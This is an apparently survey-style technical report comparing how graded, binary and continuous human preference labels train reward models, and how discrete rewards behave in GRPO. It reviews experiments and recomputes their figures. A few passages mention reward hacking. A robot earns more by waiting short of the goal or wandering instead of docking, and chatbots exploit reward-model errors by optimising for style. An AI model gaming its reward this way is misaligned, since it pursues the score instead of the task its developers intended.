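The soft label gives "slightly better" a higher loss than "significantly better", but training can barely reduce it, because no reward difference brings that loss below 0.56. The loss for "significantly better" can still fall from 0.36 to 0.20.

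Only soft labels make "slightly better" count as evidence against a large gap between the two rewards. Under the other methods, even the weakest preference pushes the rewards further apart, though by less as the gap grows.

All three methods depend on numbers that someone chose. Using margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 means assuming that the levels are equally spaced, the same assumption that makes averaging ratings doubtful.

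### "Slightly better" as a share of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, offer a way to choose the soft labels. They interpret each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer A, and they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer that answer. When an annotator rates A slightly better, the developer can then use 0.75 as the label in the loss.

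Their one assumption is that the labels are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = P(A \succ B)$$

where $Z$ is the label from a randomly chosen annotator and $P(A \succ B)$ is the true share of the population that prefers A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition that Francis Galton wrote about in 1907. The 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

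Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A. Each of these patterns of labels satisfies the assumption:

| Available labels | Labels that annotators give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 from 80%, 1 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

All three would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, because the loss depends on the labels only through their average. When data is limited, the noisier labels are more likely to make the model inaccurate.

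Liu and colleagues formalize this as a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise in a dataset of a given size. When it is lower, a model's performance on the training data is a more reliable guide to its performance on new data. The proof treats a coarse label as a random draw with probabilities set by the fine label. For example, a 0.75 becomes a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 0 otherwise. Because the draw adds only noise, the complexity with binary feedback is at least as high as with any finer labels that satisfy the assumption.

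"At least as high" allows for a tie. If annotators have five levels but use only the highest and lowest, the other three add nothing. The theorem also compares guarantees, so it doesn't imply that every reward model trained on finer labels will be better.

The assumption can fail. If everyone prefers A because it has one fewer typo, as in the earlier example, the true share who prefer A is 1, but everyone calls A only slightly better, so the average label is 0.75. The proposed instruction would fix this if annotators followed it, but they would then be predicting other people's choices instead of reporting how much better A is.

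Liu and colleagues say their assumption is no stricter than the usual one for binary feedback. The equation is the same, but it is much easier to satisfy with two labels. If annotators are a random sample of the population and report their own choices, the average binary label equals the population share. With five labels, annotators also have to use the middle levels correctly.

The experiments don't test whether people can do this, because no people supplied the labels. A reward model with 27 billion parameters estimated the probability that one answer was better than the other, and the researchers drew labels from that probability in a way that satisfied the assumption. They then trained two much smaller models five times on each kind of label. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers:

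| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. Going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three to five added 0.8 for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On new pairs from the training dataset, all label types scored within 0.6 points of one another. With a different loss, the hinge loss, five levels beat two by only 0.8 points on RewardBench for the Llama model.

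A second experiment varied the share of ties in a fixed total of 32,768 comparisons. Both models became more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset when ties made up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the data. On RewardBench, accuracy rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three, so the claim that ties improve training holds only for data from the training dataset. Training failed when every comparison was a tie, because a reward model can fit ties perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

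### Learning the distances between levels

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers from the data. They apply the ordered logit model, described earlier for single ratings, to the difference between two answers' rewards. On Nvidia's scale, six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven ranges, one for each level from -3 to +3, with ties in the middle.

They test two losses. The likelihood loss is the usual negative logarithm of the label's probability. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty of $-\ln \sigma(u)$ for every threshold, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold to the reward difference, made negative if the difference is on the wrong side of the threshold.

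Suppose the thresholds are at -3, -1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a positive label favours A, and A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's.

| Label | Range of differences | Probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | below -3 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 9.87 |
| -2 | -3 to -1.5 | 0.06 | 2.85 | 5.87 |
| -1 | -1.5 to -0.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 | 3.37 |
| 0 | -0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
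| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.87 |
| +3 | above 3 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 3.87 |

The all-threshold loss is harsher on large mistakes. It is also lowest for +1, the level whose range contains the difference, while the likelihood loss is slightly lower for +2 because that range is wider. (The paper's all-threshold formula gives 0 and +1 the same range, apparently because of a slip in numbering the thresholds. The figures here use the ranges in the table.)

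With these thresholds, the likelihood loss has zero gradient for a label of +1, because a reward difference of 1.0 is already in the middle of that label's range. For a label of +3, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.88 and moves the rewards further apart.

Meta's method with a margin of 3 gives exactly the same push and the same loss of 2.13, because in the ordered logit $\sigma(d - m)$ is the probability of a label at least as strong as the one whose range starts at $m$. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more". A margin can be read as a lower threshold in the model of Afsharrad and colleagues, though they criticise margins for having no model of how people choose labels. The margin loss lacks an upper threshold and a way to learn where the thresholds should be.

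#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If the reward model puts every training pair in the right range, it can lower the loss by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor. In the example, a label of +1 has a loss of 1.41. Doubling everything puts the difference at 2, in a range from 1 to 3, and the loss falls to 0.77. Multiplying by ten instead lowers it to 0.01, though each pair's label and place in the order stay the same. A pair in the wrong range stops this growth, because its loss rises with the scale. The plain Bradley-Terry model has the same problem when everyone prefers A.

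Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add $\lambda \sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to the loss, where $\zeta_k$ are the thresholds and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda = 1$ they settled quickly, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ they moved in sudden jumps before settling. The researchers excluded versions of the model saved during the jumps because their rewards were unreliable.

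The penalty still requires a developer to choose a number. It also fixes the scale of the rewards, because they have to fit between the thresholds.

#### The symmetry constraint

The symmetric version requires each negative threshold to mirror a positive one. If A has to be 3 ahead of B to count as much better, B also has to be 3 ahead of A to count as much better. This cuts the number of thresholds to learn from six to three. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if people's labels change only in sign when the two answers swap places.

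They suggest that real labels might be asymmetric because people may be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. But "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" describe the same judgement, so an asymmetry in the thresholds would more naturally reflect the order in which annotators saw the answers. In Nvidia's data, annotators preferred the second answer slightly more often, in 41.6 per cent of pairs compared with 36.5 per cent for the first. Wang and colleagues mention that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which would explain the difference without any bias.

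### Testing the claims against the tables

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of two Nvidia datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another test of picking the better answer. They describe the symmetric version with the likelihood loss as their most effective method, with the best average in most settings. These are its scores beside the best result from the margin, scaled and soft-label methods:

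| Dataset and base model | RewardBench, symmetric | RewardBench, best older method | RM-Bench, symmetric | RM-Bench, best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
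| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

The symmetric version has the best average in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench, though several of these wins are by less than one point. Its advantage is clearer across all six settings, because no single rival does well in every one. On average, it beats the scaled loss by about 2 points on both benchmarks, the margin loss by 3 on RewardBench and 1 on RM-Bench, and soft labels by 4 to 5.

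Each figure comes from one training run, and the results seem to vary a lot by chance. The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in ten of twelve comparisons, once by 8 points on RewardBench. The asymmetric model has only three extra parameters beyond the base model's 7 or 8 billion, so it would be surprising if they did that much harm. Afsharrad and colleagues take the result as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but unstable training could also explain it.

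Results for the older methods are also unsettled. Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss scored higher than the margin loss on RewardBench (92.7 against 91.5) and that the margin loss did no better than plain Bradley-Terry. In the newer experiments, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

#### Predicting the exact level

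The figures in the paper's main text are for HelpSteer3 validation data, where the symmetric model predicts the exact level about 55 per cent of the time and comes within one level about 85 per cent of the time. On the held-out HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, it was exactly right 29.7 per cent of the time and within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. On the HelpSteer2 training data it was exactly right 60.2 per cent of the time, so much of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new pairs.

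To check whether thresholds could be added later, the researchers also trained models with the older losses, froze them, and then fitted thresholds. The best of these reached only 16.1 per cent exact accuracy and 48.7 per cent within one level. They conclude that developers have to fit the thresholds and the rewards together.

But the frozen models are weak baselines. In the full HelpSteer2 data, 22 per cent of pairs have an average label of 0 and another 33 per cent have -1 or +1. If the test set is similar, always guessing a tie would be exactly right 22 per cent of the time and within one level 55 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the frozen models. The symmetric model beats this guess by about 8 points on exact accuracy and 17 points on accuracy within one level.

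#### The size of the errors

On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry ranked the worse answer first 433 times and the symmetric model did so 282 times, or 35 per cent less often. Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors, which they say fell by 87 per cent. When plain Bradley-Terry was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.83 points higher on average, and sometimes 20 points higher. The symmetric model's errors averaged 0.50 points, and none was above about 2.5.

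But the two models' rewards are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the symmetric model's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the Bradley-Terry model's. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.6 would lower that model's average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap, which the researchers didn't do. The reduction in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but it comes from one run of each model. The comparison also leaves out the margin, scaled and soft-label methods.

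#### Wrong labels

The researchers also corrupted between 25 and 100 per cent of the training labels, either by moving a label up or down one level or by replacing it with a level chosen at random.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, random level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

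Moving every label up or down with equal probability did no harm. These moves had no consistent bias for the learned thresholds to absorb, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic noise and credit the thresholds with absorbing it. They didn't test an annotator who always marks one level too high.

A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference, and RewardBench checks only which answer gets the higher reward. The result therefore suggests that precise strength labels matter little for this benchmark, which is a problem for a method designed to use them. The scores also range from 80.8 to 84.6 in no clear order, so gaps of two or three points in the main results could easily be due to chance.

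Random labels did more damage. The paper says that performance with a quarter of the labels randomised matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench (65.5 against 65.4), but the RewardBench score fell by about 4 points.

### Keeping only the strong preferences

*ResponseRank* (2025) tested stated preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators marked each preference as clear or slight. Using these labels raised the RewardBench score by 0.6 points over plain Bradley-Terry, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The paper attributes this result to noise in self-reported strength and to one label being much more common than the other. A version that inferred strength from agreement between annotators did better, matching the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. This fits Liu and colleagues' idea that a useful label should reflect how many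 people agree.

Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, its benefits shrank as the team scaled up. Annotators still marked four levels of strength, but according to Liu and colleagues, Meta trained only on the top two, treated them as equal, and discarded the weaker preferences. Liu and colleagues call this a waste of labels that took annotators time to produce. But Llama 2's reward model had agreed with annotators on only 55 to 61 per cent of the weaker preferences, so many of those labels may have been little more than guesses.

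## Two values, several levels or a continuous scale

If Meta could train Llama 3 without most of the distinctions its annotators recorded, a simpler question might have worked just as well. The simplest question has two possible answers, and its defenders think people answer it more reliably. Other researchers would instead let people mark any point on a continuous scale.

### The case for two values

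*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) uses binary feedback in a system where several people train the same agent. Each trainer says whether the agent has just taken the best available action. Guo and colleagues argue that this takes less thought than picking a score, and that mistakes in binary feedback are easier to correct.

If each trainer chooses correctly between two ratings 80 per cent of the time and the trainers make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five 94 per cent. Five ratings from 1 to 10 may not contain a majority, and one very harsh trainer can pull the average down a long way.

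The system also learns whom to trust. A new trainer starts with a trust of 0.5, the value for someone who guesses, and the trust then follows the evidence:

$$P = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the evidence that the trainer is reliable and $\beta$ the evidence against. Suppose a trainer with a trust of 0.9 says that an action was right, and two trainers with a trust of 0.6 say that it was wrong. A simple majority sides with the two. So does a vote weighted by trust, by 1.2 to 0.9. But if the trust values are accurate, Bayes' rule gives an 80 per cent chance that the action was right, because two weak trainers are more likely to be wrong together than one strong trainer is to be wrong alone. Guo and colleagues blend the Bayesian estimate with the weighted vote and rely more on the vote while they still know little about the trainers.

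The agent never sees the correct answers, so a trainer gains trust by agreeing with the system's own decisions. If most trainers share a mistake, a trainer who is right loses trust. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare binary feedback with ratings in either experiment, so their claim about how much effort it takes to correct mistakes is untested.

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that people find it easier to call an action good or bad than to give it a number. Their operators watched recordings of an agent playing video games and could also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. The system added a reward based on this feedback to the game's own score. In a bowling game, the agent averaged about 180 points, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

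The "cannot tell" option addresses a weakness of binary scales, which turn many small inconsistencies in ratings into a few large ones on borderline answers. Someone who would rate an answer 7 today and 8 tomorrow calls it good both times, so the inconsistency disappears. But someone who wavers between 5 and 6 may call the same answer bad today and good tomorrow, which reverses the reward.

The reward also depends on how the question is worded. Guo and colleagues' trainers say whether an action was the best one, so the second-best action gets the same negative reward as a disastrous one.

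### The case for a continuous scale

People round their impressions to fit a rating scale. If items are spread evenly over a range of quality and the scale has $K$ levels of equal width, rounding removes $1/K^2$ of the variance in quality. This loss is 25 per cent for two levels, 11 per cent for three, 4 per cent for five, 1 per cent for ten and almost nothing for a slider.

A slider may also be less work. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) cites a suggestion by Krieg that people find it easier to mark the exact point they have in mind than to choose which of a few boxes it belongs in. This is the opposite of the argument for binary feedback. Both are plausible, because choosing between "good" and "bad" is easy when an answer is terrible but annoying when it is mediocre.

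The calculation also shows that using more than about ten levels adds little. Going from two levels to five recovers 21 per cent of the variance, while going from ten levels to a perfect slider recovers 1 per cent.

### How much information a rating carries

A scale with $K$ levels can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits per rating, which is 1 bit for two levels, 2.3 for five and 3.3 for ten. A rater reaches the maximum only by using every level equally often and never making a mistake. In general, the information is

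$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Q)$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $Q$ is the true quality, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is small if the rater keeps giving the same score. The second is large if the rater gives different scores to items of the same quality.

Suppose answers are equally likely to deserve each level from 1 to 10, and the rater picks at random among the levels within two points of the right one. An answer that deserves a 6 gets anything from 4 to 8, and one that deserves a 10 gets 8, 9 or 10.

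| Scale | Bits per rating |
|---|---|
| 10 levels, no mistakes | 3.32 |
| 3 equally common levels, no mistakes | 1.58 |
| 10 levels, up to two points off | 1.20 |
| The same noisy ratings, merged into 1-3, 4-7 and 8-10 | 0.87 |

The noisy 10-point scale carries less information than the clean 3-point one, but merging the noisy ratings into three levels loses even more. A short scale is better only if the simpler question makes raters more accurate. It may well do so when they can't decide whether a decent answer deserves a 6 or a 7, but it won't help a rater who has misread the answer.

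A rating also carries less information when the rater uses the levels unevenly. If a rater gives 80 per cent of answers a 4 out of 5 and divides the rest equally among the other levels, each rating carries at most about 1.1 bits.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three language models as judges that scored answers from 0 to 100. They used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 75 and nearly 100 per cent of their scores were multiples of five. Using the entropy of the scores, the paper calculates that the 101-point scale was equivalent to about 9 to 12 equally used levels, and a 5-point scale to about 3 to 4. The 101-point scores carried roughly 3.2 to 3.6 bits out of a possible 6.7, and some of that may be noise, since entropy measures only how varied the scores are.

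Longer scales still helped to separate the best answer from the rest. With binary scores, two or more answers tied for first place on 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, compared with 40 to 47 per cent on the 101-point scale. Some common statistics don't reveal this problem. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and a binary judge accepts A and B. This judge scores 0.82 out of 1 on Kendall's tau-b, which measures agreement between two orderings and adjusts for ties, but a system that picks at random between the accepted answers finds the best one only half the time. The binary format came first for two of the three judges by tau-b, but last for two of them by tau-a, which doesn't adjust for ties.

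### Evidence from questionnaires

Psychologists have argued about the number of levels for a century. Symonds recommended seven in 1924, while others have defended every number from two to more than twenty. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 respondents, mostly students, to rate the service in a shop or restaurant on each of eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

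| Levels | Agreement with own later ratings | Correlation with overall rating | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

The last three columns are respondents' own ratings of the scales, out of 100.

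Agreement with later ratings peaked at 0.94, for the scales with eight and nine levels. These were significantly more repeatable than the scales with two, three, four and 101 levels. The scales' correlations with the overall rating didn't differ significantly. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten levels, but add that a shorter scale may be better when people are in a hurry.

Respondents rated the two-level scale less easy to use than the five-level scale and barely quicker. They also gave it 18 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings, by far the lowest score in the study.

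Other reviews reach similar numbers. According to *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, an influential review by Cox concluded that two or three options carry too little information and that more than nine aren't worthwhile. Cox also thought no single number suits every purpose, because people differ in how many levels they can tell apart. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* found that reliability rose from 0.64-0.67 with four levels to 0.72-0.82 with eleven. Six- and eleven-level scales were more reliable when people had chosen the length themselves. This gives some support to letting raters pick their own number of classes, as Kharyal and colleagues did with robot clips.

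Yang and colleagues think earlier studies underrated continuous scales, partly because researchers grouped slider positions into categories before analysing them. They ran a simulation using a model that handles both categorical and continuous responses. In a test of 11 questions taken by 200 people, reliability rose from 0.810 with three levels to 0.848 with seven and 0.856 on the continuous scale. In a test of 61 questions, the corresponding figures were 0.967, 0.975 and 0.977. The number of levels matters less in long tests because rounding errors average out over many questions. They can't average out in a single rating of a chatbot's answer, so extra levels probably improve its reliability more than these figures suggest.

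The simulation couldn't have favoured a short scale. Yang and colleagues made every discrete rating by rounding a continuous one, so the simulated people were as precise with a hundred levels as with three. Their second study is better evidence because it used 3,434 Taiwanese school students' real ratings of how much they liked various activities. Reliability again rose quickly up to seven or eight levels and then more slowly and unevenly. For one group of interests, reliability was 0.63 with five levels, 0.73 with seven, 0.80 with twenty and 0.84 with a slider.

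A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still produce poor rewards. Some people always mark near the top of the scale, and a reliability statistic can count that habit as a real difference between people. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites estimates that such habits account for up to a quarter of the variation in scores, and a finding that their share is larger on a 6-point scale than on a 4-point one. In reward training, the same habits are miscalibration. Questionnaires also compare people, while a reward model has to compare the items that people judged. The psychometric evidence is therefore a better argument against very short scales than for very long ones.

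### A slider between two trajectories

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested a slider for comparing two robot trajectories, $P$ and $Q$. The position $\psi$ runs from -1 (strongly prefer $Q$) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer $P$). In their model, a person who makes no mistakes sets it to

$$\psi = \frac{r_P - r_Q}{\alpha \, \delta}$$

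where $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how large a share of that difference counts as a strong preference. The slider stops at -1 and 1. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.4, and any difference of 5 or more puts it at 1.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the robot's speed and the height of its path, so the algorithm has to find the weights. Choosing $P$ over $Q$ rules out every set of weights that makes $Q$ better. A slider position of 0.4 also rules out every set that makes $P$ better by the wrong amount, which leaves far fewer candidates. The algorithm must also estimate $\alpha$, because some people push the slider to the end much sooner than others.

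Wilde and colleagues prove that if people make no mistakes, the worst-case error with the slider is never larger than with choices. They then simulated people teaching a car to drive, with a small amount of random error, and compared the slider with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". After 20 questions, the estimated weights were closer to the true ones with the slider, with a similarity of 0.86 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect. (Their appendix gives 0.90 and 0.79.) The car's behaviour improved less, from 97 per cent of the best possible reward with choices to 100 per cent with the slider. The slider's better results are unsurprising, because the simulated people followed the same formula that the algorithm assumed.

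Real people made more mistakes. In two experiments, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot how they preferred it to bring a drink to a customer. They answered ten questions with each method, and the slider had 21 positions. After a pilot study with three people, Wilde and colleagues set the typical error to 0.35, or three and a half positions. If the intended positions were evenly spread, each answer would then carry less than 1 bit of information, out of a possible 4.4. The researchers suspect that the error estimate is so high partly because their model of the user is wrong.

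The researchers scored each learned reward by the logarithm of the probability it gave to ten further slider answers. When the system picked its questions at random, the slider scored -36 and choices -51. When it picked the most informative questions, the slider scored -29 and choices -46. Both differences were highly significant. A further check in the first experiment, with slider answers and choices mixed together, also favoured the slider, so its advantage wasn't only due to testing on slider answers. But giving all 21 slider positions equal probability would score about -30, assuming natural logarithms. The rewards learned from choices therefore predicted much worse than a uniform guess, while those learned from the slider did somewhat worse with random questions and about as well with informative ones.

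Participants then watched the trajectory that scored highest under each learned reward and rated it from 1 to 5. Trajectories learned from choices got slightly higher ratings than those learned from the slider when the questions were random (3.9 against 3.6), but slightly lower ones when the questions were informative (4.2 against 4.5). Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough for such a simple task.

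People also found choices easier than the slider, rating them 4.5 to 3.8 in the first experiment and 4.6 to 3.6 in the second. Surprisingly, they didn't find the slider more expressive. Choices scored slightly higher in the first experiment, and both methods scored 4.3 in the second. This conflicts with Preston and Colman's finding that people feel constrained by short scales, perhaps because the "about equal" option removes the most annoying part of a forced choice.

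### Drawing a reward over time

In reward sketching, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve showing how well the robot is doing at each moment. If the task is to put a block in a box, the curve might rise as the gripper approaches the block, rise further when it lifts the block, and drop if the block falls. Every moment has its own score, so nobody has to work out which action a score refers to.

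Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, trained a reward model on such curves. They used the model to score all their recordings, including those made for other tasks, and then trained agents on the scored recordings without running the robot. The resulting agents controlled real robots and sometimes did better than people operating the robots remotely.

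Wilde and colleagues object that sketching requires people to score different parts of a trajectory, which is harder than comparing two whole ones. Developers also need to be careful when turning a sketch into a reward. If the height of the curve is the reward at each step and the episode ends on success, a robot can earn more by waiting just short of the goal than by finishing, just as the robot that was supposed to dock with its charger could earn more by wandering.

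### Ties in group-relative training

The number of levels has a particular effect in GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group. Suppose four answers score 5, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. The developer can use these scores directly or turn them into passes (1) and fails (0). These are the resulting advantages:

| Reward | First answer (5) | Second answer (5) | Third answer (7) | Fourth answer (9) |
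|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | -0.90 | -0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Pass mark of 7 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass mark of 9 | -0.58 | -0.58 | -0.58 | 1.73 |
| Pass mark of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 7, the third answer gets the same reward as the fourth, and with a pass mark of 9, it gets the same reward as the first two. With a pass mark of 10, every answer fails and gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. For binary rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a passing answer when a share $p$ of the group passes, so a pass counts for more when fewer answers pass.

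Groups without any signal can be common. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a language model on school maths problems in groups of four answers, and in 69 per cent of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong. The average success rate gives too low an estimate of this share when some problems are harder for the model than others. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, all four answers will get the same reward in about one group in eight. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, its average is the same, but this happens in every group.

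Graded scores can give an answer with a good method and an arithmetic slip more credit than a nonsensical one. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping such partial credit. Its judge answers a yes-or-no question about each criterion in a list, and the method combines the answers into a graded reward. Eight equally weighted criteria produce a scale with nine levels.

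Nie and colleagues kept the binary scores but stopped comparing each answer with the rest of its group. A right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one -1, so training on a group of four wrong answers makes all four less likely. Their model then solved 73.8 per cent of the test problems, against 28.4 per cent with a standard group-relative method. The result held across seven runs, but the evidence from a second model and a harder test was weaker.

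#### When graded scores mislead

Graded scores, like anchors, let GRPO reward the best of four bad answers. With binary scores, all four would fail and get an advantage of 0. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this problem with graded scores by comparing each answer with the group mean or the pass mark, whichever is higher. If four answers score 2, 2, 2 and 5 and the pass mark is 7, the differences are -5, -5, -5 and -2, so none of them gets a positive advantage. Once the group mean is above the pass mark, an answer has to beat the mean to get a positive advantage. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way on coding did better at maths than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on maths did better at coding.

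Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences between scores count as much as large ones. Scores of 5, 5, 5.02 and 5.04 give the same advantages as 5, 5, 7 and 9, although the differences are a hundred times smaller. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes a variant that leaves out the division, so small differences stay small.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in a system trained to recommend items. A fractional reward gave each item the share of people who had named it, while a binary reward gave it 1 if anyone had. With 40 people, the fractional reward could give an item named by one person as large an advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. In another model, when the researchers also controlled the length of the lists, the fractional reward did about as well as the binary one,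 so they describe the amplification as a worst case.

#### Comparing discrete and continuous rewards

Equally good answers should get the same score, but *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models often score them very differently. One prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model gave -1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and -19.3 to Robert Farah, who shared the men's doubles title. It gave -18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. Training with GRPO would treat those gaps as differences in quality and make the chatbot avoid naming doubles champions.

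Their remedy is to run the reward model many times with random parts switched off. The spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the model is, and the method uses this spread to group answers that will share a reward, so the number of levels can differ from one prompt to the next. The researchers prove that a good set of levels removes false differences without hiding real ones, but they assume that the reward model's errors are smaller than half the gap between levels. The cut points also have to be in the right place, because by their formula a cut through the middle of a set of equally good answers gives different rewards to half of the pairs.

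After training on unlabelled prompts, models given discrete rewards never did significantly worse on tests of maths and instruction following than models given the original scores, and they often did much better. Discrete rewards also helped when the researchers deliberately mixed a reward for style into the main reward, whereas continuous scores led the model to optimise for style and do worse on the task.

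*Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar result for a chatbot trained to respond with empathy. The continuous reward was the estimated probability that an answer was better than a reference answer, and the discrete reward recorded only which of the two answers was better. With an ordinary reward model, the discrete reward led to better results, and the chatbot took longer to start exploiting errors in the reward.

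A small change in the number of levels seems to matter less. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 5-point and 7-point scales for AI judges on a set of medical questions, with scores of 0.263 and 0.254 respectively. The method averages the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so an answer can receive 3.6 on either scale. This recovers much of the detail that a short scale would lose. White and colleagues also found no single best number of classes in their robot experiments.

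*ReDit* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Viswanathan and colleagues. It argues that discrete rewards slow down training because they vary too little, so it adds random noise to them. The noise leaves the average reward unchanged, and the paper reports faster learning and better results. The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of variation in the reward. ReDit draws new noise each time, so the model can't learn which answers will get a higher reward from it. A reward model that scores a certain style too highly makes the same error every time, and a chatbot can learn to exploit it.

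## How consistently people use each scale

A person may rate the same behaviour 7 today and 5 tomorrow. Critics of multi-level scores argue that such changes make the numbers too unstable to use as rewards. To test this, researchers have to have people rate the same behaviour more than once.

### Scoring the same clip twice

Yu and colleagues did this with 90 crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips, each showing one movement of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of the workers marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same 100 played again unannounced. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

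| Type of judgement | Agreement between showings | Expected from guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

The first column of figures comes from the study. The other two were calculated for this report, assuming a guesser who picks every level equally often. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over guessing people achieved. For the good-or-bad scale, this is (76.3 - 50) / (100 - 50), or 53 per cent.

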